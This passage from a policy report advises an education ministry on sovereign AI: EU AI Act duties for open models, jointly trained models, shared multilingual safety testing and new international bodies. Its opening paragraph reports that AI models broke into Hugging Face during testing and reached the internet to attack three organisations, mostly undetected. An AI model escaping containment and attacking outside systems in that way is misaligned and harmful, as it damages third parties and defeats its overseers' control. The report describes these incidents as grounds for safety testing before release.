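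Tests at the point of sale also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and Anthropic has since reported that its models got onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed at the time, according to Just Security, although OpenAI says its security team spotted the activity. A rule that applied only to products would not have covered either case.

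### The European rules for open models

The EU's AI Act already applies some of these ideas. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two. A licence that forbids some uses, as Llama's does, may not qualify for the exemption.

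Open models lose this exemption if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, so it stays below the line. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token and would cross the line after:

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens

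Open and closed models above the threshold face the same duties. Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the code encourages them to build in safeguards beforehand and warn people who use the model in their own products.

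| | EU AI Act | *Beyond the Binary* | Just Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models face the strictest rules? | Those with systemic risk, usually judged by computing | Those whose risks the developer can't show it can mitigate | Those capable enough to be dangerous |
| Who judges safety? | Mainly the developer, under the Commission's supervision | Independent evaluators and standard-setters | An outside tester |
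| Must a model pass before release? | No | Yes, for the weights | Yes, for the American market |

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would stop hosts in Europe from offering an open model, but it wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

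Adapted models largely escape the Act's rules for model developers. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model normally counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The continued pre-training described earlier takes one three-hundredth of that computing. This spares the ministry a lot of paperwork, but extra training on that scale can weaken a model's safeguards, as it may have done with Typhoon and Nordic-Llama. A better rule would require a short safety test after any substantial retraining, however little computing it took.

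### Building a model together

Countries that can't afford a leading model could build one jointly. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that IBM and Meta started in 2023, wants to organise this. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a first planning workshop in Paris in May, with about 30 researchers and institutional partners. Partners would pool computing, talent and data to train a shared base model. Each would keep control of its own data and run its own version, adapted to its language and laws. The reasoning is that people won't use a sovereign model much weaker than the best foreign ones, however well it fits their values.

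The AI Alliance's account of the workshop gives no budget, so the figures here are a rough estimate. If the partners trained a model on 30 trillion tokens, using as many weights per token as Kimi K3, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 13 million chip-hours, costing $39 million. If failed runs, data and staff raised the total tenfold, 20 countries would pay about $20 million each. Switzerland's computing for Apertus would have cost about $18 million at the same hourly price. Each partner would get a much stronger model for roughly the price of a modest national one, but would have to pay again every year or so to keep up with the frontier.

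One of the project's workstreams concerns distributed weight updates, which should let partners train together without handing over their data. In the standard form of this technique, each partner trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends back only the changes to the weights. A coordinator then combines them:

θ_new = θ + s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂ + … + s_nΔ_n

Here θ stands for the shared model's weights, Δ₁ for the first partner's changes and s₁ for the share those changes receive. The shares add up to 1. Suppose three partners hold 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the text. If the shares follow the amount of text, the smallest partner's changes receive only 5 per cent. Equal shares would raise this to 33 per cent, but would probably make the model worse overall, because changes based on little text are less reliable. Setting the shares is a technical decision that also determines whose language and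 values the base model learns.

Leaving contested values to each partner's own version avoids many arguments, but the partners still have to agree on what to filter from the shared text, which safeguards every version must keep, and who holds the weights. If they publish the weights, nobody can cut off a partner's access, but the model carries the usual risks of open weights. If only members hold them, the project needs rules for expelling a member, and one careless member could leak the model.

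Some middle powers (countries with influence but no leading developer) are interested in a more ambitious "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems that combines open-source models with hardware from various suppliers. According to the Stanford memo, this is viable only if a coalition agrees on common standards for buying and using AI, so that its members can pool their purchasing power. The EU follows similar reasoning in its efforts at technological sovereignty.

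The coalition would be hard to hold together. Suppose ten countries each promise $50 million a year, and the United States then offers one of them assured access to its best models on favourable terms. If that country leaves, the other nine must each pay about $56 million to keep the same budget, which makes a similar US offer more attractive to them. The memo predicts that Washington will make such separate deals if it regards a third stack as a threat to its security. The best way to keep members might be to start with something cheap that they want even if others leave, such as shared text and tests in their own languages.

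### Sharing the work of safety testing

A country that uses a foreign model, an adapted one or its own needs to know whether the model behaves safely in its language. Few countries can test this alone, but the work is fairly cheap. The joint test of two models in ten languages used up to 699 prompts per language. If a reviewer judges 20 answers an hour and earns $28 to $90 an hour, as the annotators mentioned earlier did, three reviewers could check one model's answers in one language for about $3,000 to $9,500. Even at the upper rate, checking 50 languages would cost less than $500,000 per model, plus translation.

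A test of that size can detect the largest problems. If a model gives acceptable answers to 85 per cent of 699 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For any one of the five kinds of harm, with 140 prompts, it is about 6 points. The test would easily have detected the 31-point difference between two models in Swahili, but detecting a 4-point difference would require more prompts.

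Testers should keep part of each set of questions secret and publish the rest, so that small developers can use it to improve their models. These developers would also benefit from ready-made safety examples in their languages and a free test before release.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the natural organiser. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its members are the United States and the nine participants in the joint test in ten languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network's later test of agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

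The network's founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations and the network as a way to promote cooperation. In July 2026 the members published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which offers other testers voluntary best practice on choosing and running tests. Members evidently don't regard the network as neutral, since NIST announced in February that its centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

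Two other initiatives from July 2026 involve many more countries. On 23 July, digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both the United States and China, agreed the Chengdu Statement. In the text published by APEC (2026), they "encourage" members to support locally tailored AI, share knowledge and technology voluntarily on "mutually acceptable terms", and back open-source models with strong security assurance. They also encourage voluntary exchanges about security. Under the statement, nobody has to test a model, pay for anyone else's tests or keep supplying a customer. The ministers name data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse as risks, but do not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

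The passage on open source still has some diplomatic value, since the ministers agreed to it the week Washington was debating a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The ministry could quote the passage in a negotiation but couldn't enforce it.

A week earlier, on 16 July, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI.

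China has offered some concrete help. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries. But the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists aims such as "beneficial, safe and fair" development without any duty to test models or guarantee supply.

Experts differ on what the organisation will become. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make state control of information seem normal. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it mostly repackages help that China already gave to individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. She also thinks it could benefit safety by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models as more countries adopt them.

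That would be worth pursuing because the two groups of countries barely overlap. Of the 37 members that SESEC listed in July, only Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes. China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, which are also SESEC members, are not on any of the three American companies' lists of supported countries. Users in many member countries are likely to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and their governments are not represented among the institutes that run the joint tests. Kenya could propose that the two groups share questions and results, which neither side would have to treat as a political concession.

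### What should the education ministry choose?

A ministry in a supported country with a well-resourced language should probably start with a foreign API and carefully tested standing instructions. It should also keep an open-weight model on disk and practise switching to it before exam season. If the API were then cut off for 60 days once every ten years, the ministry would use the weaker model for an average of six days a year. That is not a reason to use the weaker model all year unless it is also cheaper.

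Whether running Kimi K3 is cheaper than using an API depends on the number of pupils. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year in staff, on top of the processors. At the prices used earlier, K3 becomes cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 at about 100,000 pupils and cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 230,000. A ministry with 20,000 pupils should use the API or a much smaller open model, or share machines with its neighbours.

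A neglected language affects the choice more than a small budget does. If the leading models write poor Lao, instructions won't fix that, and the ministry needs a model trained on more Lao. It may not have to build one, because regional models already exist. AI Class ASEAN, a learning platform for South-East Asia, runs its chatbot on Singapore's SEA-LION models, according to Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026). Laos could contribute textbooks and reviewers to a regional project like SEA-LION for far less than a national model would cost. For a language with almost no digital text, a government should spend first on acquiring text.

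The risk of being cut off matters most for countries that already lack access or are likely to lose it. A ministry in Cuba can't buy from the leading American companies, so it needs open weights from the start, and a supply of processors that sanctions won't interrupt. A ministry in a country with poor relations with Washington should run its tutor on an open-weight model and use any API only as an extra. A rich country that fears losing both American models and new Chinese weights has the strongest reason to join a shared project, or to keep a team that could train a model if it had to.

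In each case, the ministry should set aside money for local raters and for a safety test after every round of adaptation. If it can afford only one for a tutor that children will use, it should choose the safety test.

| Policy | Does it improve value match? | Does it reduce cut-off risk? | Does it preserve safe behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured access | Only if it covers adaptation | Yes, if the supplier's government makes a credible promise | Yes, through the developer's safeguards |
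| Localisation within fixed rules | Yes, for whoever sets the values | No | Mostly, if the minimum is clear |
| Tiered release of weights | Yes, for models that qualify | Yes, with somewhat weaker models | Better than unrestricted release, if the leading developers all take part |
| Market access after testing | No | No, and a failed test can end access | Yes for hosted models, much less for downloads |
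| Shared development | Probably, if partners adapt the base model | Yes, if each partner holds the weights | Only if partners test their own versions |
| Shared safety testing | Indirectly, by helping buyers choose | No | Yes, especially in neglected languages |
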